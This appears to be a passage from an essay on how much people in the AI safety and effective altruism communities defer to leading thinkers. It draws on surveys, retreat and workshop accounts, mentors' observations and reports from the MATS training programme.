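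Influence from writing is just as ambiguous. Six authors (Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander) account for 101 mentions. Since one person could list several of them, between 11% and 31% of respondents named at least one, and at least 69% named none. These figures may understate how much the field follows these writers, because a university group's reading list may consist largely of their work, and the group's members would reasonably credit the group instead.

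A survey like this would come closer to measuring deference if it also asked respondents what their main influence was wrong about. Someone who still can't name anything after three years in the field has probably taken a lot on trust.

### Whose timelines people borrow

Sam Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted AI timelines had worked them out for themselves, and that everything the community knew about timelines might come from about ten people. A commenter on Clarke's post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach some threshold very soon. They had heard it from smart people they trusted. The commenter traced the forecast through a couple of them to Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Hassabis was proved right about a year later, so deferring worked in this case, but the people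 the commenter asked may all have been repeating his forecast.

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum answered the survey that Clarke circulated with the post. It asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about AI timelines. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, report that the two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report for Open Philanthropy forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

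Clarke and McCaffary also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report into an Open Philanthropy cluster, because they judged that these views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They grouped Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, and left Kokotajlo on his own. A respondent who listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano would appear to have consulted three authorities, but may mostly have been relying on one line of reasoning. The same double counting makes an information cascade hard to notice for the people in it.

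A commenter had expected less variety, but suspected that some of the less popular authorities deferred to the more popular ones, which would mean the tally understated deference. The same commenter was surprised by how little weight respondents gave to the forecasting site Metaculus and to surveys of AI researchers in general, but did not mind, since many researchers in those surveys gave inconsistent answers. Respondents who deferred mostly deferred to a few people in or near their own community.

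The popularity of "myself" is harder to interpret. Having an inside view earns respect on these forums, so people who have one, or would like to, had more reason to take part. Another commenter pointed out that anonymity doesn't solve this, because people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. The commenter suggested that the question was really "Who do people claim to defer to?" Respondents also weren't told how much work it takes to turn a borrowed view into an independent one. Someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model could fairly have answered "myself" or "Cotra".

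People can also be honestly mistaken about how much they defer. A commenter on Clarke's earlier post described someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons and feels persuaded by the reasons, when it was mostly the speaker's reputation that persuaded them. The listener rarely knows which counterarguments the speaker left out. Clarke admitted to having done this "loads". Asking people how much they defer is a poor way to measure it if they can't tell when they are deferring.

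The survey can't show what share of people defer, because it was small, anyone could answer, and the question assumed that respondents deferred to somebody, even if only themselves. It's better evidence of which authorities forum users looked to in 2022, and their concentration on Cotra is too large to dismiss.

A third commenter proposed measuring deference as it happens. Researchers would ask people for a probability, show them somebody else's, and ask again. Under one simple rule, a person's new odds should equal their old odds multiplied by the other person's. Someone who starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and then learns that an expert says 60% (3 to 2) should move to 3 to 8, or about 27%. Someone who moves to 60% has adopted the expert's view, and someone who stays at 20% has ignored it. The rule assumes that the two people have separate evidence and would otherwise have started from even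 odds, so it wouldn't suit every question about AI. But the researchers could also attribute the same number to a famous forecaster for some participants and to a stranger for others. Comparing the two groups would show how much the name mattered without relying on people to report their own deference.

### Whether people can make the case themselves

People who have assessed the reasons for a view should usually be able to give them. *A basic argument for AI risk* quotes an estimate by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that about 50 people in the world could make a case for working on alignment that he wouldn't think clearly flawed. Shah had asked at least 19 people for such a case, and two had succeeded. He first remembered one success in about 20, then went back and counted. One of the two argued that AI risk was more than trivially likely, and the other that it was a speculative worry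 but worth investigating.

Shah didn't say in that passage who the 19 were or how he picked them, which makes the result very hard to use. It would be unremarkable among students at their first conference but alarming among people running research teams. Even if the 19 were a random sample of the field, two successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 33%.

A weak argument also isn't a sign of deference. Someone who worked out their own case for alignment over a weekend might well get it wrong and fail Shah's test, while someone who had memorised a mentor's best argument might pass. And Shah was the only judge, in a field where capable people often think each other's arguments are clearly flawed.

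The post that quotes Shah is an example. Its author was surprised by the result and spent 45 minutes writing a case: an entity of godlike intelligence would be frightening, AI moves closer to that every year, nobody has a proven way to make such systems safe, and so many people would be affected that influencing the outcome is worth a great deal. The last step assumes that somebody can influence the outcome, the same gap a reader found in Nanda's two-number pitch. Shah might have rejected this argument, but writing one is close to the opposite of what Bob did.

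Follow-up questions would better distinguish people who understand the case for alignment work from people repeating a mentor's argument. If Shah had answered each argument with an unfamiliar objection, the first group could have said which step it undermined and how much of the conclusion would still hold, while the second would more likely have been stuck. If the people Shah asked were at all typical, his result suggests that many people who accept the case couldn't defend it against a demanding colleague, whatever their reason for accepting it.

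### How much researchers disagree

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven experts thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. They also disagreed about what mistakes the field had made. This much disagreement would be surprising if the field had copied its opinions from a few thinkers.

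However, the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and asked them to avoid deferring in their answers. Both choices would increase disagreement, so ordinary members of the field, asked casually, would probably give more similar answers. The sample also included no one from MIRI, because no one there was available.

Four of the 17 interviewees thought that many people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves. Alex Turner worried about "hero worship" of leading thinkers, Ole Jorgensen thought lots of people were deferring without realising it, and Daniel Filan disliked hearing people ask for the community-approved way to do something. The other 13 didn't necessarily disagree, since the topic didn't come up in every interview. Eight of the 17 called the field too insular. Holly Elmore suspected that this was deliberate, because rationalists had wanted to work only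 with people who saw things as they did. These complaints come from people who know the field well, but most are about other people's thinking, which is easier to misjudge than one's own.

The similarity of people's opinions is at best a rough guide to how much they defer. Filan pointed out that many people once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about, and that they now expected it to resemble a language model. They may have been following one another, or they may have responded independently to the same impressive new evidence. A field split between followers of Yudkowsky and followers of Christiano would also look healthily divided, even if nobody in it had assessed the arguments for themselves.

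In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, ran a survey comparing what about 125 alignment researchers believed with what they thought their colleagues believed. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results, and AE Studio's longer account, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, compares the researchers with about 250 effective altruists. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on the two forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible participant. Most of the researchers were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

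The researchers predicted quite accurately which kinds of alignment research their colleagues considered promising, but did badly on several bigger questions. Most of them didn't expect AGI within five years, yet they thought their colleagues generally did. They also overestimated how many colleagues saw alignment research and progress in AI's capabilities as incompatible, and how pessimistic their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

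Mistakes like these make deference much less useful to a newcomer. Someone who joined in early 2024 and sensibly deferred to the field on timelines would have asked around, heard that everyone expected AGI within five years, and adopted a view that most of the researchers surveyed didn't hold. AE Studio didn't find out where the false impression came from. Perhaps people with short timelines talked about them more, or those with longer timelines kept quiet, as many of Asch's students did when they could see which line was right.

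The effective altruists made a similar mistake. They predicted that their community would rate AI risk at 4.43 on a five-point scale, but the actual rating was 3.84. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, who had run much larger surveys, thought AE Studio had overstated how lukewarm effective altruists were about AI, since those most involved in the movement gave it high priority. If so, respondents may have been guessing the opinions of the people they heard from most.

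In their written comments, some researchers called the field small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders, and worried that it had no good way to correct itself. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these comments and gave no count, so it's unclear how many researchers held this view. As a group, though, the researchers generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, and they didn't think existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

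### Agreeable people and respect for experts

A personality test might show whether recruiting had filled the field with people who go along with others. AE Studio gave alignment researchers and effective altruists a standard questionnaire on five broad traits. The alignment researchers scored slightly below the general population on agreeableness, which covers cooperativeness and friendliness, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. The effective altruists scored significantly higher than both the alignment researchers and the general population. On a separate scale that measures respect for authority, loyalty and tradition, alignment researchers and effective altruists both scored low.

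This is weak evidence against the idea that AI safety selects for people like Bob. It would be stronger if agreeable people were known to conform more, but Franzen and Mader found no clear link. The respondents were also volunteers from a forum who described themselves. And someone with little respect for authority in general can still have great respect for a particular blogger.

The *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Julie Pedersen and David Moss, gives some reason to take that last possibility seriously. It asked whether the EA community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics instead of embracing contrarian views. Respondents were mildly against this on average, and those who gave AI risk a high priority tended to be more against it. This may show independence, but it could also reflect the "anti-deference" that the psychologist Geoffrey Miller warned about in a comment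 on Clarke's post, in which members of a community dismiss outside experts such as the AI sceptic Gary Marcus because their friends do. Those people would give the same survey answer as people who had read Marcus carefully and found mistakes. A question about deferring to experts within the movement would have been more informative, but the survey didn't include one.

### What the field's leaders believe

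The newest survey of leading figures was conducted in February 2026, before a summit for people who work on existential risk. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. They agreed much more closely on timelines, and half of them expected the chance of AGI to reach 50% between 2031 and 2036.

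A researcher who commented on the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because those people shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by some of the group's most central members, polled them, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. The researcher guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of serious thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One organiser accepted that the summit selected for concern about existential risk, but said that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any memos.

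Another commenter suggested a better test than counting how many schools of thought were in the room. An organiser could check whether the few people in each school who criticise the consensus most sharply were invited. The commenter guessed that this summit would get a middling score.

Attendees disagreed with some of the field's existing priorities. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover, traditionally the field's central fear. 73% wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. That might reflect independent judgment by people with long experience, but it might also reflect the influence of the memos, since several of the popular ones made the same case.

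Selection alone would make specialists more worried than outsiders, even if every specialist thought independently. A commenter on Clarke's post illustrated this with philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. Most atheists presumably see little reason to make a career of the subject, just as people who doubt AI risk have little reason to work on AI safety. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their greatest worry. This isn't directly comparable with the summit's 25%, because a researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about a harm that is happening now. But one would expect this gap if concerned people choose the field, even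 if nobody deferred.

### Whether the year people joined makes a difference

No survey described here compares how much AI safety researchers defer between those who joined in different years or by different routes, though that would be a good way to see what recruiting does. The closest evidence comes from the EA Survey, a regular survey of effective altruists, and is about which causes people support.

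In Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Pedersen and Moss tested whether age, year of joining, gender, ethnicity, being a student or self-rated involvement in the movement predicted the priorities of roughly 1,850 respondents to the 2024 survey. Involvement was "by far the strongest predictor". Highly involved respondents would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, which here include catastrophic risks such as AI, compared with 29.7% among less involved respondents. The year someone joined made no substantial difference to how they would divide resources. Similarly, in the 2022 *EA Survey*, 47% of highly involved respondents most favoured only a longtermist cause, compared with 26% of the less involved.

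So people deep in the movement think differently from people at its edge, which could reflect persuasion, social pressure or selection.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42% of effective altruists had switched their main cause since joining. Of those, 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk, which is about 23% of all respondents. This figure leaves out everyone who had quit by 2019, and it can't distinguish people who were persuaded from people who conformed.

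People also leave over disagreements about causes. In the comments on *EA Survey 2020*, by David Moss and Jacob Schmiess, a reader said that many people they knew had lost interest because of the movement's preoccupation with the far future. One of the survey's researchers agreed that this could partly explain the link between involvement and cause priorities. In 2019, differing cause preferences were the second most common reason people gave for becoming less interested in EA over the previous year. The link held even among people who had joined in the same year, so newer members with different views can't account for all of it.

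The researcher also suggested a way to estimate how many people had left. Suppose that 100 people who joined in 2016 favoured global poverty, and that past surveys suggest 20 of them would have switched to another cause by 2020, so about 80 should still favour it. If the survey reached people equally well in both years but found only 50 in 2020, the other 30 had probably left. People also stop answering surveys for mundane reasons, and the researcher expected many complications.

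None of this would settle whether the people who left were thinking for themselves. Someone who quits because the movement has turned to AI may have found a flaw in the argument for that shift, or may just be deferring to different experts, such as the charity evaluators who first persuaded them to give to malaria prevention.

AE Studio has published the anonymised answers to its survey, including how long respondents had been involved, so anyone could check whether newer alignment researchers agree with one another more than experienced ones do. With about 125 respondents, only a large difference would be detectable. Coefficient Giving has much more detailed histories of how its 329 respondents entered the field, but it can't share their individual written answers.

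## First-hand accounts from recruits, organisers and mentors

A few recruits, organisers and mentors have described at length what people said at retreats and why the retreats changed careers. A survey can record that someone's career changed, but not these details. The first-hand accounts can show how someone comes to defer, though not how often it happens.

### A retreat three months after joining

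The fullest account from a recruit is *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). Its author, whom a commenter calls Dave, had recently resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group and left the movement. As a first-year student he heard a rumour that the group was a cult. Intrigued, he took its introductory course that spring and felt he had found his people.

When Dave asked how to get more involved, the organisers told him about a conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people building groups focused on the long-term future. He went to both just three months after getting involved. He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations, but at the retreat he felt lost. People kept discussing ideas he knew nothing about, and he would nod and occasionally say "that makes sense". He knew he shouldn't change his mind much after any one conversation. But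 almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it.

Their agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Most people at a retreat for longtermist organisers would favour AI safety whether or not it is the most important cause, because few people who disagreed would apply. Unlike most of Asch's students, who seem to have known that the group was wrong, Dave sincerely changed his mind.

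At later events, Dave found that people rewarded him socially for saying he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and didn't ask for his reasons. When he began to doubt these views, they expected him to explain why. He thinks experienced members usually get excited when newcomers take AI safety seriously and start suggesting training and internships. He would like them to ask newcomers more often why they take it seriously.

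Dave blames the retreat format for some of this. He says people who disagree stand out in an unfamiliar place, and five days packed with conversation leave no time to look up counterarguments. Anyone who investigates afterwards has to argue themselves out of a belief they already hold.

His own later experience counts against that explanation. As president he hosted a retreat for students from four universities, all new to EA. He thought the social side went well, but he didn't convince any of them to take EA seriously, and he felt he had failed, even though he knew that converting people wasn't supposed to be the goal. This retreat also took students out of their usual surroundings, but believers weren't in the majority. Two retreats are weak evidence, but they suggest that who attends matters more than the format.

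### Whom the organiser followed up

In the last week of an introductory course he led, Dave asked the five participants which problem they considered most pressing. One picked climate change and two picked global health. The other two picked AI safety, although they had never studied or worked on AI. Dave put his time into getting those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three.

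If an organiser did this every term with the same result, everyone in the advanced courses would favour AI safety, although only 40% of the people who finished the introductory course did. This filter selects for a conclusion, regardless of how people reached it. It would drop a careful thinker who had chosen global health and keep an equally careful one who had chosen AI safety. It harms independent judgment later, when the next newcomers meet a group in which everyone agrees.

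Dave now thinks that something has probably gone wrong when a person with no background in AI picks AI safety after an introductory course. He is less suspicious of someone who picks a mainstream cause, since there was more reason to favour it beforehand. That seems too harsh on people who pick AI safety and too easy on those who pick a mainstream cause. The two who chose global health may have kept the opinion they arrived with, which takes no more independence than adopting the facilitator's.

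Every highly engaged effective altruist Dave knew had settled on AI safety, except those already committed to animal welfare, who stayed with it, and those with a strong background in biology, who went into preventing pandemics. These two groups may have been harder to sway because they already knew or cared about something else, though a biologist also has a good practical reason to work on pandemics. Dave doubted that many people in any of the three groups had compared causes rigorously, and thought few would admit to deferring, because choosing a cause carefully is so central to effective altruism.

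He also suspected that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence people. He thought those who become highly engaged mostly had a similar outlook already. If that's right, a group's uniform opinions are weak evidence of deference. But this explanation doesn't fit Dave's own case, since he adopted a new view within days and took months to drop it.

Dave dropped it after rereading several criticisms of EA, including Hawking's. His account therefore isn't fully independent support for Hawking's argument, because he had just read about Alice and Bob and may well remember his own past in those terms. He also admitted to writing more aggressively than he had intended. His reports of what he did, such as which students he followed up with, are more reliable than his explanations of why people believed things.

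### Pressure and doubt among senior people

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, wrote a long reply. He too had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own views was that they might have been very different if he had ended up among different people. His account suggests that the pressure isn't confined to first-year students.

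MacAskill thought it was very hard for a group to work out what is true while also trying to change the world. To someone who expects the world to end soon, a person who disagrees is at best useless and at worst spreading misinformation. He added that local organisers can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. Hawking used Goodhart's law to describe the same problem.

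But MacAskill also thought the core researchers were often much less certain than the mood of the community suggested. Most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford were fairly sceptical that AI posed an existential risk. MacAskill himself thought longtermism was far from obvious, and a focus on near-term AI risk even less so.

This is reassuring about the researchers, but it makes the recruiting look worse, because some newcomers never hear about senior people's doubts. Dave spent a whole retreat asking people what they thought and left with the impression that the question was nearly settled. AE Studio later found that alignment researchers similarly misjudged their colleagues' timelines.

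MacAskill's main suggestion was that AI safety should have a movement separate from EA. He wanted to protect EA because he feared AI safety would otherwise "end up eating" it. A commenter who had reached AI safety through EA's principles objected that people who had done so still belonged in EA.

Separating AI safety groups from groups that also cover other causes could reduce or increase deference within AI safety. A student who joins an AI safety group already knows what it's about, so nobody has to steer them from malaria towards AI over eight weeks. But they will meet fewer people who work on malaria and might ask why AI should come first. Some of this separation has already happened, according to Asya Bergal, the grantmaker who wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

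### A reasoning workshop turns to AI safety

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on techniques for thinking and making decisions. According to CFAR (2025), it was active from 2012 to 2020, played a significant part in forming the rationality and AI safety communities, and then went fairly quiet until mid-2025.

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), Anna Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on people trying to reduce existential risk, especially from AI. She said the field lacked good collective reasoning more than it lacked people who endorsed AI safety, and that CFAR didn't want to spread a viewpoint without the reasoning behind it. This stated aim is close to the opposite of intense recruiting.

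Readers worried about the effect anyway. One commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* predicted stronger pressure on participants to accept the community's consensus that AI safety was important, instead of thinking it through. Another had loved a CFAR workshop that May, and said they went partly because CFAR was, or at least pretended to be, separate from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. This person fully supported better reasoning but was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI, and doubted they were the only one.

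That comment is one of the few in which a questioner explains beforehand what might keep them away. The commenter was still open to being convinced about AI, which makes them the kind of person the field would want at a workshop. CFAR replied that the general workshops would continue for now, partly because it valued an independent rationality community and needed the revenue.

### What talking about AI risk did to people

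In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) described twelve years of conversations with a few hundred people who were coming to take advanced AI seriously. She guessed that this change in outlook was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some people agonised over whether they could still buy a hot chocolate. Others lost their sense of when to trust their own judgment. In her caricature, they reasoned that because AI risk was so important, they should pick "some random person" at MIRI or a similar organisation and assume that person knew more about their careers than they did.

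In this account, people defer because they have accepted a conclusion that makes their old ways of deciding feel inadequate. They need not have been deferential before. A recruiter who carefully screened out people like Bob could still end up with a group that defers.

Salamon thought CFAR had sometimes made this worse. People arrive with habits that protect them from nonsense: they dismiss ideas that sound absurd, trust a feeling of distaste, say they don't know, or keep an odd belief from affecting the rest of their lives. These habits also stop them thinking about AI risk, so an instructor who wants to help them think about it will look for ways to switch the habits off, which Salamon called disabling parts of their "epistemic immune system". People may then find it easier to believe something true about AI, but they also become worse at spotting certain kinds of false claim.

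She used her own experience as a maths tutor to show how an instructor could do this unknowingly. Some months into the job, she noticed that she had been learning to prompt her students to act as though her explanations made sense, even when they didn't. She liked it when they nodded, so she had become good at getting them to nod. Dave's retreat shows the same pattern from the listener's side. When listeners keep saying "that makes sense", an organiser gets no sign that they are lost.

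Salamon guessed that effects like these at CFAR were large enough to matter but not overwhelming. She knew the workshops well and had little to gain by criticising them, so her account deserves weight. But she had no comparison group, and she may have talked most with people who were struggling. In a later post, *Comment reply*, she judged that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped in developing a way of reasoning that helps with problems like AI risk.

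Several people replied to Salamon with their own stories. Rose Hadshar had learned about EA from her partner, who argued until she had to either accept conclusions she disliked or admit defeat. She admitted defeat. It hadn't occurred to her to say that she was still unhappy with the argument, didn't know why, and wasn't going to change her mind yet. Alice protects herself this way when she can't refute something on the spot.

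Hadshar took a job she strongly disliked and spent much of her spare time building a community for a cause that didn't excite her. She had given in to an argument and was soon recruiting others, much as Hawking feared. Reading a D. H. Lawrence novel eventually convinced her that life was too short to be miserable, and she did other things for a while. She later went back to work on the long-term future because she had decided she wanted to.

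Ben Pace had a more positive experience. For a period at university he spent time only with people who cared about existential risk, because others seemed dull and unimportant. He also lost interest in claims he couldn't check or understand for himself, and for a long time couldn't talk to his mother about politics. He became less willing to defer to outsiders at the same time as he stopped spending time with them.

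On his twentieth birthday, Pace gave ten friends a half-hour presentation of his life plan. A week later he noticed that it explained how to judge a plan but not how to come up with one. Of the options people talked about, he had picked the only one that passed his test, publishing machine learning papers, and it suited him terribly. Checking the plan carefully hadn't protected him, because he had let other people supply the only option. Even so, he credited CFAR's and LessWrong's ideas with making him more competent and honest, and called his difficulties transitional.

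Kaj Sotala suggested that selection explained some of what Salamon saw. He had experienced many of the same disruptions, but traced them to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. He thought people who feel this way might be especially drawn to a system that promises the correct way to think and act, in the hope that following it would make the feelings stop. His account resembles Barker's finding that many converts had gone through a period of low confidence, though he was generalising mainly from himself and people he knew.

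### Newcomers who want the approved answer

Salamon also ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, where participants would ask which careers to go into if they wanted to help. In *Narrative Syncing*, she describes these conversations through "Alec", a composite of several people.

When she told Alec that she wasn't sure and recommended he develop his own view of the problem, he seemed frustrated and asked why he had even signed up. When she told him to study machine learning and apply to AI safety organisations, he said "Okay", and she felt vaguely dirty afterwards. She later decided that Alec had really wanted to know which careers would make her and the community see him as a committed member, not to learn about AI.

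If Salamon had the conversation again, she would tell Alec directly that the group had no approved answer and that others in the field might disagree with her. She accepted some blame for his confusion. Elsewhere in the programme she signalled that she helped decide who belonged to the community and which ideas counted as legitimate, so Alec had good reason to think her opinion of his career would matter.

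Alec may instead have wanted ordinary career advice, and been annoyed to travel to a workshop and hear that he should work it out himself. Salamon inferred his motives largely from his manner, and she says not everyone who asked the question behaved like this. Alec would also learn from her proposed answer what he must appear to do to belong. If he hears that people there form their own views, he may start presenting borrowed opinions as his own.

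As a mentor, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen noticed much the same thing. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he says he has mentored newcomers extensively at CFAR, MIRI, MATS and several other programmes. He tried hard to get them to face the fact that researchers hadn't agreed on even the basic approach to alignment. At workshops he saw many of them ask established experts, including him, what was important and what to work on. He describes them as "downloading a consensus to defer to", and says he never figured out how to get them to see this, or to see why it mattered.

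Benson-Tilsen complained that newcomers didn't notice they were deferring, and so wouldn't know to revisit the question later. But he met them at the stage when they had the most reason to defer. To find out whether the deference lasted, someone would have to ask the same people two years later why they were working on their current problem.

Benson-Tilsen's and Salamon's observations are not fully independent, because the two moved in the same circles and both had thought a lot about deference, which primed them to notice it. Still, Benson-Tilsen tried to stop newcomers from deferring to him and mostly failed, which is hard to explain if pressure from recruiters is the only cause of deference. Many newcomers seem to want someone to tell them what to do, and if a mentor refuses, they may turn to another expert.

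### Recruits who argued back or went their own way

Bergal's post includes nine career stories from people she thinks are now doing valuable work, along with their views on what influenced them most. Several of them were much less passive than Alec.

Catherine Brewer joined Oxford's EA group as a student, made friends there who were interested in AI safety, and "argued with them a bunch". The arguments got Brewer interested too. Brewer estimates having started to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner because of those friends. Brewer then did two fellowships, and found the one at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, particularly helpful because it left time to develop independent opinions.

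Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, went to Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk. He left persuaded that the risk was a big deal but less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to deal with it, so he had evidently assessed the two claims separately. But he also said that the "absurd" amount of money spent on each participant felt like a signal that it was worth it for him specifically to think about the subject. Such spending can make people feel important without giving them any reason to believe the arguments, so both the spending and the arguments may have contributed to his acceptance of the risk.

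Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, and started AI safety research on the side in 2022. During MATS in 2023, he concluded that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research to build them.

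Hobbhahn showed independent judgment in seeing a gap that more experienced people had left. But his mentor at MATS was Evan Hubinger, who had helped to introduce the idea of deceptive alignment, and Hobbhahn says that people he looked up to had nudged him towards AI safety early on. He seems to have taken on a threat model from others and then decided for himself what to do about it. A field could do well with many people like that, provided that the threat model is right.

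Some of the other stories also involve slow or partial agreement:

- Neel Nanda, who later proposed the two-number pitch, came across LessWrong and EA at 14 but still considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague" at university. An adviser at 80,000 Hours told him to gather information instead of waiting until he was certain. He took three AI safety internships before accepting a job at Anthropic.
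- Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided she wasn't interested in research, and later founded a conference about AI.
- Ryan Kidd sent an organiser of MATS a document explaining how he would improve the programme while he was still taking part in it. The organisers invited him to join them, and he has helped to lead it since late 2022.

Kidd's criticism of how MATS ran clearly helped his career. But he wasn't questioning whether MATS should exist, and an organisation can be much less welcoming of that kind of criticism.

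The stories contain plenty of social influence too. Adam Kaufman made most of his close friends in Harvard's AI safety group. He said he probably needed to be around smart people who were convinced of the problem to seriously consider working on it. He also became more convinced as language models improved, so his friends weren't his only source of evidence. Gabriel Wu credited students in the same group with believing in him and reminding him to apply for things. Although a sceptic could compare both of them to Bob, Wu was describing encouragement, which can help someone act on a view they have reached on their own.

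Only Brewer's story mentions arguing with the people who introduced the idea. That may be because Bergal asked people how they came to do their work and what had influenced them, which gave them little reason to list old objections. She also says she cherry-picked the stories to some extent. Most are lightly edited summaries by Anthropic's model Claude, with quotations from the people themselves. A one-paragraph summary of a whole career can easily leave out a year of doubt.

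Bergal was also making the case for more recruiting, so she had no reason to include anyone who regretted joining. She acknowledges in an appendix that such work can misrepresent key ideas or alienate people who would otherwise have sympathised. The nine stories still refute the strongest version of the worry, because they show that people recruited in the way critics describe have argued, disagreed with the favoured research or found their own direction, and gone on to influential jobs.

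### People who never write an account

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the field's culture as a whole rather than individual recruits. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they analysed its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that the community's recruiting and its ways of producing knowledge reinforce each other. This fits what Dave and Salamon described. But forums and competitions mostly provide evidence about the people who take part in them, and two members who post the same view may have reached it in very different ways.

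The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* are similarly limited because everyone the interviewer approached already accepted to some degree that AI was an existential risk.

People who left after one meeting are almost entirely missing from these accounts. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 students go to a first session, and 100 stay, 300 leave later and 600 never return. If one in 20 of those who stay eventually writes about it, along with one in 100 of those who leave later and one in 1,000 of those who never return, the three groups would write an average of five, three and 0.6 accounts. The students who never returned would be 60% of the audience but write 7% of the accounts. The real imbalance could easily be worse, because someone who spent one evening with a group has little to write about and no reason to visit its forum.

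The few second-hand accounts of people who stay away don't always suggest that they questioned the arguments. Many people told Salamon that they avoided thinking about advanced AI because they feared that doing so would destabilise them. One commenter on her post described clever, open-minded friends who were terrified of CFAR's techniques and furious at the suggestion that they might rearrange their degrees. The commenter guessed that the friends had correctly predicted how much their lives would change. The friends may have been protecting something they valued without judging whether the arguments were sound.

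People also tend to remember being persuaded of a view if they still hold it, and being pressured into it if they have since dropped it. Dave had stopped prioritising AI safety when he wrote that retreats can be manipulative, while the people in Bergal's post still work on AI. If he had stayed, he might have described the same kind of retreat as helping him understand the problem.

For this reason, Hadshar is probably a better witness than either. She returned to the kind of work she had once been argued into, so she had no need to discredit it, yet she said she had given in the first time. Floyd remained convinced of the risk but also said the money was flattering. Neither can say how common their experience was, but both show that someone can first accept a view for poor reasons and later hold it for good ones.

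## Training programmes that try to protect independent judgment

Benson-Tilsen tried to stop newcomers from deferring to him and mostly failed. A training programme has more options than a single mentor, because it decides who gets in, what participants have to write and who judges their work. Several programmes have used these options to try to protect independent judgment, and their own reports give rough evidence of how well this worked.

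### What MATS changed in 2023

In 2023, critics accused AI safety programmes of growing the field too fast. One worry was that participants would defer to their mentors and never examine important assumptions. MATS called these concerns real and described how it was addressing them.

MATS staff told participants to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor understood the problem without treating that view as settled. A month into the in-person programme, each participant had to submit a research plan. The plan named a threat model and gave a theory of change, an account of how the project would reduce the threat, before setting out the work. MATS sorts participants into streams, each with its own mentor and agenda. People in a stream usually shared an office, but MATS tried to mix the streams in its housing and discussion groups. It also invited speakers with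 opposing views on alignment. Participants could take problems to support staff who had no role in evaluating them.

In the research plan, participants have to explain how their project would help, a question Shlegeris once asked a researcher. Someone reading the plan can't tell whether a participant took the whole answer from a mentor, but participants at least have to write one down.

That summer, 60 people did research with 15 mentors, and MATS published a review. Participants' plans scored an average of 74 out of 100. They tended to lose the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and fewer on the proposed work. Some participants had neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't want to stay on, and some mentors had encouraged participants to put their research first.

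The discussion groups, which were meant to limit mentors' influence, did worse. They met four times during the remote training before the research. About a quarter of the participants attended no meetings, and only about 15% attended all four. The groups failed partly because participants followed their mentors' instructions. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some had explicitly told participants to give the course a low priority.

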